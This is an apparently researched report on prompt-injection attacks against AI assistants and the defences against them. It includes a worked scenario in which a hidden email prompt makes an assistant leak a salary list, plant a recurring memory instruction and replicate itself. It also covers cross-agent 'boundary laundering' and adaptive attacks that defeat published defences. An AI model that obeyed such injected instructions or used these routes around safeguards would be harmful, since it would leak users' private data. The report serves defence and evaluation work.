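| Freysa | A message made an agent transfer real money | Harm to an unwilling victim |
| AiXBT | An agent's operators lost about $105,000 | That a prompt alone was enough |

No case in the table, including the two that involve cryptocurrency, shows an outsider causing an unwilling victim a confirmed loss through a malicious prompt alone.

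Successful attacks could still have gone unnoticed. The victim of a data theft may see only a normal answer, as in Zenity's attack on Comet, and a request that sends stolen text out in a web address can look like ordinary browsing. A vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers can search for past attacks more easily than a customer can, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Microsoft and Field Effect report no known exploitation of EchoLeak, which is meaningful evidence about that one flaw, but it does not rule out undetected attacks and is little evidence about other companies' assistants.

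## Which defences work against which stage

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, so Brodt and colleagues advise developers to assume that some malicious prompts will get in and to block the later stages of the attack. Every promptware attack needs a way in and a harmful action at the end, but the stages in between are optional, and blocking one of them removes only what it would have added. For example, an assistant with no long-term memory can't carry a malicious instruction into later conversations, but it can still leak private emails in the current one.

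Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise this week's emails about the budget and send the summary to Julie, a colleague. One of those emails, sent by an attacker, contains a hidden prompt. The prompt directs the assistant to forward the company's salary list to an outside address, save an instruction in long-term memory to do so again every week, and copy the prompt into any email it writes.

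### Filtering the email and training the model

An input classifier is a program, often a small language model, that checks incoming text for malicious prompts. If it catches the budget email, the whole attack fails. Brodt and colleagues note that developers can also run classifiers on stored items and fetched web pages, which helps against the persistence and command-and-control stages.

However, classifiers miss some attacks. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tried several lightweight filters on open models such as Llama 3.2 and found that they stopped simple attacks but consistently failed against more elaborate ones. *ARGUS* (2026) points out that some attacks become clear only when the agent acts. For example, an email announcing a supplier's new bank details may have the same wording whether it is genuine or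 fraudulent.

Classifiers can also interfere with legitimate work. AgentDojo, a widely used test, gives agents 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks and plants malicious prompts in the data they read. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports one set of AgentDojo results in which an agent under attack completed 60.9% of its tasks with no defence and only 32.0% with a classifier. One likely reason is that discarding a suspicious email also discards the information the user wanted. Two simpler methods did better, although both depend on the model following a cue. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text raised the figure to 69.9%, and marking the retrieved text as untrusted raised it to 66.2%.

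Vendors also train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's next, and text from emails or web pages last. A model trained this way should summarise the budget email and ignore the instructions in it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested further training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, using the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before training and 0.91% or 0% afterwards, depending on the training method. The model also completed more tasks after training.

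Other training has made models less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025), which describes a filter of the same name, left a training method called SecAlign out of its comparison because models trained with it did poorly on the AgentDojo benchmark even without attacks. Ranking instructions by source also fails if the application mislabels the source, as OpenClaw did when it labelled strangers' group-chat messages as the user's.

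### Fixing the plan before reading the email

A developer can also limit what an injection can change. In a plan-then-execute design, the model plans the task from the user's request alone, and the application keeps to that plan whatever the emails contain. Here, the plan is to fetch the budget emails, summarise them and send the summary to Julie, so the malicious prompt can't add a step that forwards the salary list or writes to memory.

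A malicious prompt can still change the data passed between steps, such as the figures in the summary. The protection also covers only one request. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers developed delayed invocation, the technique behind the Gemini window attack, to get round this kind of design, because the model makes a new plan after the user's next message.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. It would handle the request to summarise the emails as follows:

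1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in Python for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the emails. Their text goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the developer's security policies.

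The malicious prompt reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the prompt, it can't search for the salary list, write to memory or send anything. It can return a misleading summary, though, and the program will send that summary to Julie unless a policy blocks it.

The summary might also include a copy of the malicious prompt. Morris II spreads in much the same way and needs no extra step in the program, so CaMeL would not necessarily stop the copy from being sent. But if Julie's assistant also used CaMeL, the copy could not take control of its tools.

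Researchers have found other gaps in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that its policies apply to individual tool calls and can't easily express rules about a whole task, such as a requirement that something eventually happens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines what CaMeL does when its program fails. The privileged model tries again using error messages, which can depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but something harmful could still get through.

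### What CaMeL costs in lost function

Two research teams reran CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* used only the banking tasks, and its figures below are for GPT-5.2.

| Who ran the test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| | Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
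| | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL with security policies | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |

Both teams had an interest in making CaMeL look restrictive, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Even so, both found that CaMeL with its full protection stopped every attack in the test but completed well under half of the ordinary tasks.

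In the banking test, the policies caused most of the loss and prevented at most one more successful attack. Separating the two models already stops attacks that add a step. The policies can still help against attacks that misuse a step the user wanted, but the test may contain few of these.

Strict policies inevitably conflict with some ordinary requests. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The account number comes from a web page, so a policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would block the payment.

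A developer can allow limited exceptions. For example, an agent might let an untrusted email determine the subject line of a reply, but only from a fixed list of *n* categories. The attacker then controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for a list of eight, which is too few to carry a new instruction.

### When several agents each use CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection can fail when agents work together. The researchers, who include CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, built a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL and no security policies. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants.

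The database contained a malicious prompt, which never reached the planning models of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put a summary containing the prompt into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

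The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

These are averages over five models whose results differed greatly. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only mean that the test's attacks were too weak for a newer model.

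On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models therefore seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, but none of these figures include the effect of security policies.

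### Confirmation, limited tools and sandboxes

An application can ask the user before it saves anything to memory or does something risky. In the budget example, the office worker would see a request to send the salary list to an unfamiliar address and would probably refuse. A request to save a new memory should also look odd, since the worker asked only for a summary.

People can still approve a harmful request by mistake, especially if the application asks often. To ask less often, Nassi and colleagues suggest that the assistant work out what it would do with and without the outside content, and ask only if the two actions differ. They also propose a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort because it relies on the user to notice the attack.

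A request for the user's approval has to show what the application is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only the agent's final reply, which may not mention the harmful action. Most products log tool calls, but the logs are usually too long and complex for people to check. The application must also wait for the user's answer before acting. Brodt and colleagues describe a January 2026 attack on Notion AI in which the application saved the model's edits before the user approved them, and the attacker used this to steal data.

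Under least privilege, the agent has only the tools it needs for the current step. While summarising the budget emails, the assistant would have no tool for sending mail or writing to memory. This doesn't help when the attacker wants to misuse a tool the step requires, as in the competition scenario where an email assistant marked an important message as read.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that strictly limits what a program can reach. It is most useful for coding agents, because a malicious program that the agent runs can damage only what is inside the sandbox. It would do little against the budget email, because the assistant's job requires access to the mailbox and the ability to send messages.

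### Detecting a prompt that copies itself

Cohen and colleagues designed a detector for worms such as Morris II. It compares a model's input with its output and looks for the close similarity that copying produces. In the budget example, it could find the malicious prompt in the email to Julie and stop the worm from spreading. It would not stop the assistant from forwarding the salary list, because doing so doesn't copy the prompt.

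Brodt and colleagues therefore class the detector as a way to limit damage after the first infection. They expect that developers will need to update it regularly as attackers find new ways to copy prompts.

False alarms matter too, because many legitimate emails, such as replies that quote the original message, repeat what the assistant has just read. If a company sent 10,000 emails a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would hold up 100 legitimate messages daily.

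### How the kill-chain paper rates the defences

Brodt and colleagues sort published defences into 21 classes. They rate each one by how much it restricts the application, how hard it is to install and how much maintenance it needs. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are their judgements based on how each defence works.

They conclude that researchers have concentrated on stopping injections and jailbreaks and neglected some other stages. They list three classes of defence against lateral movement: self-replication detection, least privilege, and isolating sensitive data from the model. They list three more against command and control, including input classifiers, and seven against the final harmful action. They found none against reconnaissance.

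This last gap may matter less than it seems, because only one of the paper's thirty-six cases included reconnaissance. Least privilege also leaves an attacker with fewer tools to discover, though the paper doesn't list it as a defence against reconnaissance. Defences against the final action are more valuable because every attack has to reach that stage.

Brodt and colleagues also conclude that every preventive defence significantly reduces usability, though their own ratings don't fully support this. They label only three classes of defence as preventive: separating instructions from data, sandboxing, and enforcing fixed policies. They rate the first two as highly restrictive, but say that the effect of policies can range from low to high, depending on the policy.

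Some of the ratings also conflict with test results. Brodt and colleagues rate input classifiers as having little effect on usability, but the detector in *Indirect Prompt Injections* cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. They give training the same favourable rating, despite the problems that *PromptArmor* reports with SecAlign. The CaMeL reruns do support their view that separating instructions from data has a large effect on usability.

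### Google's changes after the Gemini research

Google's changes affect several stages. Google strengthened the step in which Gemini asks users to confirm risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or household devices. This should stop a malicious invitation from opening a window without the user noticing. Google also improved its link checks and uses a classifier that tries to remove malicious instructions.

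The evidence that these changes work comes from Google's own tests, which included many variations on the original prompts. Nassi and colleagues do not report an independent test. In December 2025, Noma Security described GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise in which sharing a document or calendar invitation was enough to steal company data. The attack used a similar entry point but targeted a different product, so it doesn't prove that the earlier fixes failed.

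Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much risk would remain with better defences. They did not assess Google's changes. Instead, they assumed that an assistant had five measures of their own choosing:

- isolating the agents' context windows from each other
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- comparing results with and without outside content
- requiring confirmation for operations that involve outside content
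- limiting how many agents or tools can run in a row

With these measures in place, they rated six of the fourteen threats as medium risk, four as low and four as very low. They had previously rated ten as high or above.

This improvement depends on their assumption that an attacker would then need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. With that assumption, the six likelihood factors add up to 7, an average of about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is below 1.2.

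One more point would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and make the six medium risks high. If an attacker needed only a laptop, for example, the total would rise by two points. The estimate also gives calendar misuse, which only one of the five measures addresses, the same likelihood as attacks that all five address. It is therefore a reasonable argument for using several defences, but it does not measure how well they work.

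### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences look better in tests than they would in practice because the tests use a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

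These results also make the residual-risk estimate for Gemini less reliable, since people can sometimes defeat a defence without a computing cluster. CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo calls for the same caution, because AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed. But CaMeL doesn't rely on a model to recognise attacks. Its planning model never receives the attacker's text, so rewording the prompt can't make it add a step. An adaptive attacker would have to find a flaw in the interpreter or do harm through the data alone.

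### Injection tests in developers' system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. The figures below come from press reports on Anthropic's cards, and the table includes the test conditions because they strongly affect the results. Gray Swan is the security company that ran the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success |
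|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| | | 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| | | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent | Per attempt, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| | | Per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
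| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Gray Swan | 1 attempt | 3.1% |
| | | 15 attempts | 20.0% |

Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than simple probability would suggest. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The gap is probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack. The same model's much lower 0.5% rate in the public competition includes beginners' failed attempts.

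VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports browser tests of Opus 4.8 that show the value of protecting the model with other defences. The safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 31.5% and 98% figures are for the model in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers. With thinking off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

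The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. But some attacks still succeeded in Gray Swan's broader test, so the browser result covers only one kind of agent under one set of attacks.

Companies also choose different tests, which makes their cards hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures in the table come from the card of a competitor, Anthropic, although both companies' models faced the same test.

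Schneier (2026), a co-author of the kill-chain paper, quotes these results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He concludes that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison (2026) also accepts that training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more skilled attacker would fail.

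### When the user is the attacker

Most of these defences treat the user as trusted and outside content as untrusted. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, so some of these defences protect the attacker. Pre-filled links cause a different problem.

| Defence | Malicious email | User is the attacker | Pre-filled link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Can help | Can help if it checks the user's input | Can help if it checks the user's input |
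| Training to rank instructions by source | Helps | Helps only if the request conflicts with the developer's instructions | Little help, because the text appears to be the user's |
| Fixed plan or CaMeL's two models | Prevents new steps | No help, because the attacker's request determines the plan | No help, for the same reason |
| Asking the user to confirm | Helps | No help | Helps |
| Limiting tools to the user's own rights | Little help | Helps | Little help |
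| Fixed policies outside the model | Help | Help | Help |

CaMeL's privileged model treats the user's request as trustworthy. If a shop used CaMeL for its chatbot and a customer asked it to cut every price by 10%, the model could write a program to do that. To prevent this, the shop would need to withhold permission to change prices or add a policy that forbids customers from changing them.

The customer would confirm the price cut, so a confirmation step works here only if someone else, such as a member of the shop's staff, has to approve the cut.

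Models seem to resist direct injection better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Resistance to direct injection helps a shop with a public chatbot more than it helps someone whose assistant reads strangers' emails. But a customer can keep trying new prompts, so the shop still needs limits that don't depend on the model's answer.
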